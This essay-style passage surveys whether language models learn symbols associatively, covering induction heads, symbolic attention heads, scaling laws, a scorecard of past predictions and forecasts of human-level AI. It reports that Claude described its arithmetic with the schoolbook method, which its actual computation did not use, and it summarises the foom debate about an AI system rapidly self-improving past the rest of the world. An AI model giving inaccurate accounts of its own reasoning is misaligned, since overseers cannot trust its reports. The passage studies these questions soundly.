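Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward network with one hidden layer. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues interpreted the hidden units as a key-value memory. A unit's incoming weights are the key, which detects a pattern in the text, and its outgoing weights are the value, which makes certain next words more likely. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used this idea to change individual facts in a model. After one such edit, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when they reworded the question. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) describes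 an analysis in which a shallow transformer can store a number of facts nearly proportional to its number of weights.

Much of what older language models learned worked in only one direction, like a link from a key to a value. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33 per cent of the time. Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that a systematic mind would not have this kind of gap. However, models had little trouble reversing a fact that appeared in their input, so the weakness lay in long-term storage.

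A transformer uses attention as a short-term associative memory for the text it is processing. Each token supplies a key and a value. The network computes a query for the current token, compares it with the earlier keys, and retrieves a mixture of their values. Standard attention exaggerates the differences between match scores. If one key scores 4 and another scores 1, their values are weighted in the ratio e⁴ to e¹, or about 20 to 1.

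Without this exaggeration, attention reduces to a grid like the one for Paris and Lyon. According to *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026), Imanol Schlag and colleagues proved this equivalence and showed that the grid becomes unreliable when it holds too many overlapping keys. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) points out another weakness, which is that new values are simply added, regardless of what the memory already predicts. If a text says twice that the house keys are in the drawer, the link doubles in strength. If it then says they are on the shelf, the grid holds both places. The remedy is to store only the difference between the new value and the one the memory already returns. This is Rescorla and Wagner's error-correction rule, and some recent language models apply it as they process text.

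### Copying a pattern

Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, each of which computes its own queries, keys and values. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described a type they called an induction head. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "B" next.

Suppose a story introduces someone called Tamsin Orrery and later mentions "Tamsin" again. Two heads in different layers work together:

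1. An earlier head copies information from each token to the one after it, so the vector for "Orrery" now records that "Tamsin" came before it.
2. At the second "Tamsin", the induction head's query matches any token whose vector records that "Tamsin" came before it. It finds "Orrery" and copies it to the output.

This is association by contiguity, which Hume described, and it takes only one exposure. But it works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, and in that limited respect it resembles a rule with variables. Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads appear quite suddenly during training, at about the same time as models become much better at using earlier text. They showed by intervention that the heads cause much of this improvement in small models, but their evidence for larger models was mainly that the two changes happened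 at the same time.

### Sums and rhymes

Other abilities combine links with a less familiar process. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of units indicates the answer's rough size, in the nineties. Another responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Together they produce 95. The second group amounts to a memorised addition table, and neither group carries the 1. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its explanation was the method taught in school, presumably learned from text.

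The researchers also gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it" and had it write the next line. Units for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word, and the line ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed those units, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they activated units for "green" instead, the line led up to "green".

The rhyme itself could be an ordinary association between sounds, but a chain of links from each word to the next doesn't explain how a word that has yet to appear can influence the words before it. The ravens that saved a bottle cap for later might only have been following learned values, but here the edits show that activity representing a future word helps determine the present one. However, Lindsey and colleagues said the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

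### Variables that nobody programmed

An induction head can't complete a pattern in entirely new words. Take these three lines:

- cup moon cup
- leaf road leaf
- brick salt …

The answer is "brick", but "salt" hasn't occurred before, so there is nothing to copy. This is the ABA pattern that Marcus used with infants. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such problems, made of random words, to Llama3-70B, an openly available model from Meta. It got 95 per cent right. They found three kinds of attention head, which work in sequence:

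1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the last word of each complete line with the words before it. The second "cup" matches the first word of its line. The head passes on the position of the match and largely leaves out the word itself, so the vector now represents "same as the first", or A. The second "leaf" also becomes A.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* continue the pattern of variables. Both complete lines end in A, so the third should too.
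3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that fills role A in the third line, which is "brick", and make it the output.

To test the first step, Yang and colleagues compared lines such as "cup moon cup" and "moon cup cup". Both end in "cup", but it plays a different role in each. Replacing the activity at the final "cup" with activity from the other pattern shifted the model's answer from "brick" towards "salt". The word was the same, so the activity must have carried its role. In the ablation test, switching off the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. Switching off the least relevant heads in the same layers did the same damage only when nearly all of them were removed. The symbolic induction heads were also mostly different from ordinary induction heads, with a correlation of only 0.13 between the two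 scores.

When Seidenberg and Elman trained a small network on Marcus's patterns in 1999, Marcus objected that they had told it which syllables matched. Llama was not given this information, but attention has a built-in way to compare two tokens. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested whether this built-in comparison matters by training small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB. They measured the average difference in activity between the two patterns, added it to the network's activity during a new problem, and counted how often the answer switched to the one that fit the other pattern. They call this the flip rate. A high flip rate means the network represents the pattern separately from the specific words.

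| What varied in training | Least variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Number of different words | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words that always play the same role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

Networks trained on just 50 or 100 words also developed a high flip rate, but only long after they had mastered the task another way. Variety presumably matters because a network can memorise the usual roles of 100 words, but with 10,000 words it is easier to learn the relation between them. Even when each of the 10,000 words had a fixed role in training, the networks gave correct answers after Li and Webb reversed the roles.

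Changing how attention compares tokens made little difference. A plain network with hidden layers and no attention reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps as a transformer. Li and Webb conclude that variety in the data, more than architecture, produces symbolic mechanisms.

That conclusion is too strong. All the networks, even the plain one, gave each word the same initial code wherever it appeared in the sequence, so the experiment kept one bias that makes roles easier to learn. The flip rate is also a lenient test of whether a network uses symbols. There are only two patterns to tell apart, so an internal switch with two positions would be enough to score 100 per cent. The transformers developed only the first of the three kinds of head found in Llama, and applied the rule in another way.

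Wu and colleagues' programs are more demanding because the network has to follow as many as four assignments and ignore irrelevant ones. At first it guessed numbers at random and got about 12 per cent right. It then picked the number in the first or second line, which was often the answer, and reached 56 per cent. Much later its accuracy rose above 99.9 per cent as it learned to follow each chain of assignments, passing the number from line to line in successive layers. But it still used the earlier shortcut when the right number was in the first line.

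As in human reasoning, a quick habit survives alongside a slower method. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network could follow chains of any length, but they tested only up to four steps. If each step requires later layers, a 12-layer network will run out of layers on a long enough chain, as in the problem with the five cups.

### Sentences as roles and fillers

The most extensive evidence for symbolic structure comes from a study that McCoy and colleagues published in August 2026. They tested whether networks store structure as Smolensky's tensor products, which combine each element, or filler, with a code for its role. They guessed which roles a network might use, then trained a simple equation of Smolensky's type to reproduce the network's vectors from the fillers and roles alone. If the network still works when the equation's vectors replace its own, the equation has captured the information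 the network uses.

The imitation worked almost perfectly for small networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. McCoy and colleagues then tested the vector that each of seven language models produces for the full stop at the end of a sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the whole sentence from that vector. It reconstructed simple sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet", perfectly from either the real vector or the imitation. For complicated sentences, roles based on word order ("second from the left, fourth from the right") worked much better than roles based on grammar. This suggests that, at the full stop, these models store a sentence more as a numbered list than as a grammatical tree. Because a separate network read the vectors, the test couldn't show whether the language models used this structure.

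McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a fuller test on one of the seven, OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They gave it sums, syllogisms, short computer programs and three kinds of grammatical exercise, such as turning a statement into a question. In every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the changing part of the input, then let it produce the answer. Its accuracy fell by no more than 2.4 percentage points on any task. This time the best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object".

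They could also edit part of a structure. From the model's encoding of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they subtracted the code for *clever* as the subject's adjective and added the code for *clever* as the object's adjective. The model then behaved as if it had received "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". On a task that involved changing tense, moving an adjective between subject and object worked 98 per cent of the time. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90 per cent. Changing a word's role usually required editing the vectors of other words too, so the structure is spread over the sentence.

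A network might instead have a separate code for every combination, such as *cats-as-subject*, the kind of labelling Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out of the imitation's training. If *scientist* as a subject was left out, the imitation could predict the network's code for it only if that code followed from the codes for *scientist* and for subjects in general. The imitation did much better than separate codes would allow in nearly all cases, though not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS.

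McCoy and colleagues note several limits to these impressive results. They had to guess the roles in advance, and several related coding schemes would fit equally well. They studied only tasks that a simple program could solve perfectly. They also describe the finished vectors without explaining how the network computes them. This last limit matters a lot because the researchers' own program worked out which word was the subject before the equation could encode it. Finding the subject is a large part of understanding a sentence, and the experiment doesn't show how GPT-OSS does it.

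Neat codes also don't guarantee systematic behaviour. Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found in 2020 that networks trained on *hedgehog* only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce orderly codes only for combinations that occur in the data. They compare this to an older system that stored one vector per word. Its vector for *queen* was close to *king* minus *man* plus *woman*, but if *queen* had never appeared in training, nothing would have placed its vector there.

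### Three readings

Yang and colleagues conclude that thought needs symbols and that learning can produce them. If they are right, Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a mind must contain symbols, and Marcus was wrong that symbols have to be innate. The ablation results support this conclusion for ABA patterns. The conclusion is harder to extend to everything a model does, since Claude added two numbers without using the schoolbook rules.

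McCoy and colleagues think that networks only approximate symbols, as Smolensky argued in 1988. They note that their edits failed about one time in ten, but this is weak evidence because a wrong guess about the roles would also make edits fail. Their results on the complicated sentences are better evidence. The separate network reconstructed 71 per cent of these sentences from GPT-OSS's real vectors and 96 per cent from the imitations, even though it had learned only from real vectors. The real vectors therefore seem to contain an approximate version of the structure that the equation expresses exactly. Yang and colleagues likewise found traces of particular words in heads that should carry only variables, and suggest that this might explain why content affects how models reason.

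Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably say that the networks merely implement a symbol system. Woydt and colleagues explain that, on Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, the internal states of such a network are "irrelevant for psychological theory". Imperfect rule-following alone doesn't refute this, because the voltages in a digital computer are also only approximately on or off. Systematic departures from the rules would count against it, and the shift-cipher experiments suggest that the departures are systematic, since o1 made more mistakes when the right answer was an unlikely sentence. A purely symbolic description would miss that pattern, so the view that networks approximate symbols seems the best supported of the three.

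Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, object that showing that a system behaves systematically does not explain why it does. Suppose every speaker of a tiny language knows exactly four sentences: *a* sees *a*, *a* sees *b*, *b* sees *a* and *b* sees *b*. A list could store all four, but it would not explain why nobody knows only three. A symbol system explains this by default. One could build a symbol system with a gap, such as a parser that rejects "The girl loves John", but the gap would require an extra rule that needs its own justification.

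Li and Webb's results suggest how an associationist could answer. If varied experience makes it inefficient to learn each case separately, learners will end up with general roles, and few speakers will know only three of the sentences. This would explain systematicity by how minds learn instead of by what they start with. It is only a promising idea so far, because the mistakes with *hedgehog* show that networks can still have such gaps.

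The readings have different consequences for the three statements that make up the associationist claim.

| Reading | One learning rule serves all domains | Little domain-specific structure is innate | The mind does not start with a symbol system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning produces symbols | Supported, since gradient descent produced them for language, code and logic | Possible, since the networks had no innate grammar or logic | Possible, though a mature mind has one |
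| Networks approximate symbols | Supported in the same way | Possible for the same reason | Possible, and even a mature mind may have only an approximate one |
| Networks merely implement symbols | Undecided, because this describes the result and not how it arose | Undecided | Undecided, though a mature mind has one |

Even on the readings that favour associationism, the evidence shows only that an associationist account of people is possible. The language models learned from vast amounts of text written by people who already used symbols, and Li and Webb's small networks were usually trained on millions of artificial examples. McCoy and colleagues accept that people may need some innate tendency towards symbols to learn from so much less. Making the same edits to networks trained on 10 million words would be more informative. Those networks still do poorly on questions like "Is the man who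 is tall happy?", and if they lack a general code for subjects, that would help explain why children do better.

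## Scaling measurements and the record of predictions

If one general learning rule explains most of intelligence, a network should become more capable as it gets more data, connections and computation, without anyone adding new modules. Researchers have measured very precisely how these increases affect a network's ability to predict text, but that ability is an imperfect guide to what the network can do.

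### The 2022 formula

Researchers score a model's predictions by its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Giving the right token a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and giving it 0.1 costs 2.30. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along a smooth curve as networks grow. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens each and fitted this formula to the results:

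L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (roughly, connection weights) and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure whether "salt and" will continue with *pepper* or *vinegar*. The second term is the extra loss from a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

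Doubling the data cuts the third term by about 18 per cent, since 1/2^0.28 is about 0.82. Halving that term takes about 12 times as much data. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Doubling the data lowers the third term to 0.134 and the total to about 1.91, a fall of only 1.5 per cent.

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a company with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger network and more data. For ten times the computation, Kaplan's team recommended making the network 5.5 times as large and using 1.8 times the data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplying each by about 3.2. Part of the disagreement arose because Kaplan's team lowered the learning rate on the same schedule however much data a model received, which made short training runs look less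 effective than they could have been.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. They predicted that a model a quarter of that size, trained on about four times as much data with the same amount of computation, would do better. They trained such a model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On a broad set of exam questions, it scored over seven percentage points higher.

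### Later corrections

The formula has held up better than the numbers originally fitted to it. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a published graph and estimated β = 0.366. With that value, doubling the data cuts the third term by about 22 per cent. The original researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The uncertainty they reported was also far too small. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

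Correcting the fit did not change the main advice, that parameters and data should grow together. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected fit gives about 20, the ratio Chinchilla itself used. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) went back to the original graph and also found that parameters and data should grow together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives why this advice holds. The best ratio of data to parameters is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)), where C is the amount of computation. With the corrected values this exponent is about −0.025, so a thousandfold increase in computation lowers the best ratio by only 16 per cent.

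The exponents depend on the text, however. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) assumed that α and β were equal and got 0.353 for a different collection. Long extrapolations are also less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small training runs, tested it on runs with up to 50 times the computation, and found that its predictions got worse as the gap widened. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Companies often train a small model on much more data than that because it is cheaper to run.

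### Why lower loss is not the same as intelligence

Loss averaged over all tokens can hide a large change in ability. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a sum, and training raises the model's probability for the right answer from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls by 2.2, but the average falls by only 0.0022, less than a tenth of the drop from doubling the data in the example above. A model could therefore learn arithmetic with hardly any change in its average loss. The average could also fall a good deal just because the model learned more facts about celebrities.

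Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the rest, performance worsened as loss improved, fluctuated, showed no clear trend, or jumped after a long flat stretch. Small experimental choices also affected the results. Measuring loss on a different sample of text could reverse which of two training datasets looked better, and one common-sense test showed an erratic trend in one study and a clean one in another. The models were fairly small, and some of the irregularity probably comes from the tests.

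Loss predicts a model's abilities better when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, even if their size and architecture differ.

These curves fit associationism, since performance improved without new modules for grammar or logic. They don't favour it over every rival, because a learner with an innate symbol system could also improve smoothly with more data. They also provide little evidence about children, who hear far fewer words than the models read in even the smallest of the 2022 experiments.

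### Predictions and outcomes

Sutton (2019) made the best-known argument for relying on computation in *The Bitter Lesson*, which predates the 2022 formula. He reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. He advised researchers to stop building in ideas about space or objects and to build only general methods that can discover them. He had both learning and search in mind, so his lesson is broader than associationism.

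A year later, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a language model could pick up new tasks from a few examples. In response, the essayist Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that large networks trained on varied data would keep becoming more intelligent. He reasoned that a network first learns shortcuts, such as memorising particular sums, but that with enough different sums, memorising them takes more capacity than learning to add, so the network learns to add. Li and Webb's later experiments fit this argument, since their networks mostly developed general roles when their training was varied.

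Several critics predicted that scaling would have limits. Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need built-in machinery for symbols. Browning and LeCun disagreed in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, because they think networks can learn to use symbols, but they also doubted that size alone would be enough. François Chollet, who designed the original ARC puzzles in 2019, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On his view, success at a familiar task proves little, because enough training data can produce it. More bluntly, *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that larger models would be no smarter than GPT-3.

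| Prediction | Outcome by October 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cannell, 2015: human-level AI "could be surprisingly close, and may appear suddenly", once networks match the brain's size | General learners dominate AI, but they improved over years and don't closely resemble the brain | Right about general learners; timing not yet testable |
| Sutton, 2019: "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" | The leading systems rely on learning and huge amounts of computation | Right so far |
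| Gwern, 2020: tests such as WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, "would fall by 10t parameters" (10 trillion) | GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent in 2023, against about 94 for people; companies rarely publish the size of their best models | Roughly right; size can't be checked |
| Gwern, 2020: intelligence is "simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" on a vast scale | Networks have gained many abilities, with other methods added | Not yet testable |
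| *larger language models may disappoint you*: larger models "won't be 'smart' in any way that GPT-3 is not" | Later models solve research-level mathematics problems | Wrong about the systems that followed |
| Marcus, 2018: deep learning needs other techniques to reach general intelligence | Leading systems also use tools and search, but networks learn to control them | Not yet testable |
| Marcus, 2020, with Ernest Davis: more data will improve fluency but won't produce intelligence that people can trust | Models understand far more, but still make confident mistakes | Too pessimistic about ability; partly right about trust |
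| Marcus, 2022: "scaling hasn't worked yet"; systems can't reliably draw a red cube on a blue cube | Image generators overcame this particular failure within about three years | Fair when written, since overtaken |
| Chollet, 2024: larger language models alone won't solve the ARC puzzles | Models trained to reason at length now solve nearly all of the original set | Right about size alone so far |
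| Browning and LeCun, 2022: "you can't build human-like intelligence just by scaling up" | Companies have scaled up and changed their methods at the same time | Not yet testable |

The critics' predictions did worst when they named a specific failure. In a 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun said that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models soon answered questions about this correctly. LeCun has not changed his general view, and in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), the French magazine Alliancy quotes him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

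Supporters of scaling have made mistakes too. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern made forecasts in May 2022 for the next two years and later added notes on how they had turned out. He expected large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT appeared six months later, and he calls this forecast his most important wrong prediction. He also expected networks to keep learning after release without forgetting what they knew. He later noted that research supports this but nobody yet uses it in practice. He predicted no major progress in self-driving cars, just before Waymo expanded its driverless taxi service in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

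The broadest claims on both sides are hard to test because nobody has said what would refute them. A supporter of scaling can explain a failure by saying the model was too small, and Marcus can credit a success to the tools the model used. His claim would be easier to judge if he specified which tools count as a symbol system and which tasks a network could never perform without one.

### Current trends

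Epoch AI's Capabilities Index tracks overall progress by combining many tests into one score, so that models that took different tests can be compared. The best score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. It reached 167 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Epoch estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Its more recent figure is 14 points a year. The units have no meaning outside the index, so a rise of 15 points doesn't correspond to any fixed gain in intelligence.

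METR, a research group that tests AI systems, gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve of each model's success rate against task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction that March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

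METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The leading models have therefore reached the limit of the test, and METR doesn't appear to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, and real jobs are often less clearly defined than the test tasks, so this horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace a person for two working days.

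Forecasts based on this trend depend heavily on the period used to estimate it. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 89 days when measured from 2024 and about 196 days from 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. Starting from 16 hours, a model would reach a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, after 3.4 doublings. That would take 10 months at the 89-day rate, nearly 14 at Anthropic's and 22 at the 196-day rate.

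### What the trends leave mixed together

Recent progress is weak evidence about associative learning alone, because companies changed several things at once. Epoch dates the faster growth to April 2024, and a few months later OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites a more than tenfold increase in computation for this kind of training between o1 and its successor, o3.

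Reinforcement learning also seems to follow a different curve from next-word prediction. Khatri and colleagues model the share of problems solved, R, after an amount of computation C as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting share, A the ceiling, C_mid the computation that achieves half the possible gain, and B how steeply the curve rises. These are not the A and B of the 2022 formula. Suppose a model starts at 30 per cent, its ceiling is 60 per cent, and B is 1. It reaches 45 per cent at C_mid. The next three doublings of computation bring it to 50, 54 and 57 per cent, and no amount of further training will take it past 60.

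When fitted to the first half of a training run that took 100,000 hours of processor time, this curve closely predicted the second half. But the ceiling depended on technical choices. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimate from 52 to 61 per cent, so a plateau under one method doesn't show that networks in general have reached their limit. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that extrapolation to about twice the computation was accurate in mathematics but more variable in coding and planning.

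Reinforcement learning descends from Thorndike's Law of Effect, so associationists can claim its successes. They have a weaker claim to the rest of the progress. Models now write long chains of steps that serve as external memory, run programs that calculate exactly, and search through many possible answers. Search can improve results without any learning, because a program that can recognise a correct answer can make many attempts and select one that is right.

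When a system uses tools, it is hard to tell how much of its score comes from what the network learned. Using tools doesn't make a system unintelligent, since people use paper and calculators too. A cleaner test would vary only the data and the size of the network, keeping the training method and tools the same. Companies rarely publish such comparisons for their leading models.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

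Current forecasts differ by more than 20 years. Those from the AI Futures Project are among the earliest. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI systems that outperform the best human programmers in 2027. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimates that METR's horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

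*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much later dates from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May. The median expert gave 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 2047. The survey's definition was demanding, because it required AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

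These dates are conditional on human-level AI arriving before 2100, which the panel gave a median probability of 80 per cent. An expert who held both median views would therefore put the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at about 40 per cent. Some of the disagreement with Metaculus, but probably not all of it, is about what counts as human-level AI. The institute says recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

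## What each answer would imply for AI

Whether human intelligence is associative at its core is a separate question from whether machines need what humans have, though people who argue about the future of AI often treat the two as one. A pocket calculator does long multiplication without learning anything, although a child needs years of practice to learn it. In 1997 a chess computer beat the world champion by examining about 200 million positions a second, which no human player does. But machines might need something that people have, such as a body to explore with, even if human minds start out nearly empty.

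### Four combinations

In the table, "mostly learned" means that general associative learning explains most of human intelligence, and "partly innate" means that human thought also depends on substantial built-in mechanisms.

| Human intelligence | Do machines need the same? | Likely path to human-level AI | Main limit | Warning that it is near | Disappointing result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly learned | Yes | A general learner with something like human experience | Experience of the world | Robots or simulated agents learn new tasks as fast as children | Rich experience adds little to what text already taught |
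| Mostly learned | No | Any mix of learning, search and tools that works | Data and computation | Steady gains on unfamiliar work, by whatever method | Gains stop while data and computation keep growing |
| Partly innate | Yes | Someone finds the missing mechanism and builds it in | Missing mechanisms | One change of design improves many unrelated abilities | Added machinery helps only on toy problems |
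| Partly innate | No | Training does for machines what evolution did for people | Data and computation, far beyond one person's share | Networks keep developing abilities that nobody designed | Networks stay poor wherever data are scarce |

Cannell thinks that people are general learners and that successful AI will probably resemble the brain, because the alternative is to engineer every mental mechanism by hand. Marcus disagrees about people, but he also expects machines to need what people have, which he thinks includes machinery for symbols. If progress stalled, Cannell could blame a shortage of data or computation, and Marcus could blame a missing mechanism. The stall alone wouldn't show who was right, but whatever restarted progress would be better evidence.

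If machines don't need what people have, research on infants and brains is of little use for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Recent results in mathematics support this view, at least for problems with checkable answers, since the systems had read far more than any person could and nobody had built a logic module into them. The case is weaker for other abilities. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability as things AI still lacks, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that models can now work out unfamiliar games without instructions, but continual learning and data efficiency do seem to be real gaps.

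The four combinations also differ in how much warning people would have before human-level AI arrives. If data and computation are the limit, outsiders can make a rough forecast from spending and test scores. If a mechanism is missing, AI could look disappointing until shortly after someone finds it, so a plateau would be poor evidence that human-level AI is far away.

### A few insights or a great deal of content

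The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since 2008 about how sudden such a gain could be. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they began on the blog Overcoming Bias and debated in person in 2011. "Foom" is their word for an AI system improving so quickly that it leaves the rest of the world behind.

Yudkowsky thinks intelligence rests on a few general insights about how to build a mind. His main evidence is that humans seem to have a better brain design than chimpanzees, and that this made an enormous difference. If he is right, a team that found the next such insight could pull far ahead of everyone else, especially if its system then improved itself. Hanson thinks most ability comes from accumulated content, meaning knowledge of particular subjects and specialised components that many companies build and sell to one another. Content takes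 time to gather, so he expects smaller gains, spread across many organisations. He thinks humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees by becoming able to accumulate knowledge through culture, which was a one-time gain.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives a reason to think that this gain won't happen again in AI. Animals in one generation take many billions of learning steps between them, but what they learned is lost when they die, and natural selection changes the next generation only slightly. Culture let humans pass on much more of what they learned. AI developers can already save everything a network learns, so they have no comparable loss to eliminate.

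In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, gave his position new support. The program's network gives each possible move a probability, and a search then looks ahead and usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Suppose the network gives a move 10 per cent, but the search finds that it often leads to a win and picks it 40 per cent of the time. Training moves the network's probability towards 40 per cent, so the next search starts from a better guess. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and passed the best human players after three days. It was simpler than earlier versions and played better, despite discarding centuries of human knowledge about Go. In about two years, Go programs had gone from not coming close to beating a professional to playing far beyond human level. Yudkowsky admitted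 that he had lost money betting against such speed.

But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play any number of games against itself. Yudkowsky replied that people also had the advantages of a closed game and still took centuries to learn it. That is a good answer about Go, but it doesn't extend to subjects where the facts have to come from the world. A program can't find out whether a drug is safe by playing against itself. In *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson asked for broader evidence, a dataset of software projects showing that advances in AI are unusually large and general. He doesn't rule out foom.

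The language models that followed partly supported both sides. A commenter in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought Hanson was right about the importance of human content, because the leading systems relied heavily on imitating human experts and mostly didn't produce new knowledge. The commenter also thought Yudkowsky was right to expect developers to retrain systems from scratch instead of reusing one another's parts. Models have since produced new mathematics, which weakens Hanson's point, but they learned from human text first.

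The two positions are also more compatible than they look, because a simple learning rule can acquire an enormous amount of content. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes the brain's learning algorithm as simple, but agrees with Hanson that superintelligent machines would get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources".

If this is right, the speed of progress depends on how quickly a system can gather content, which varies by subject. Gains can come within months where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. In medicine and much of business, a learner has to wait for results. If a mechanism is missing instead, finding it could improve performance in many subjects at once, which is closer to what Yudkowsky fears.

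### Learning from as little as people do

Language models need far more text than any child hears, and a reader of Cannell's essay took gaps like this as a sign that people start with stronger assumptions about the world than deep networks do. If a network with only general biases learned English from the amount of language a child hears, it would remove one of the best remaining arguments for innate knowledge of grammar. If the network succeeded only after engineers built in grammar or concepts such as object and agent, the argument for innate knowledge would become much stronger.

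The practical effects would be large in either case. Machines could master subjects with few records, such as rare diseases, languages with few speakers or the procedures of a single company. Training wouldn't necessarily become cheap, because a learner might make up for scarce data by going over the same material hundreds of times. If training did become cheap, many more organisations could train capable systems, and governments could no longer oversee AI just by watching the largest data centres.

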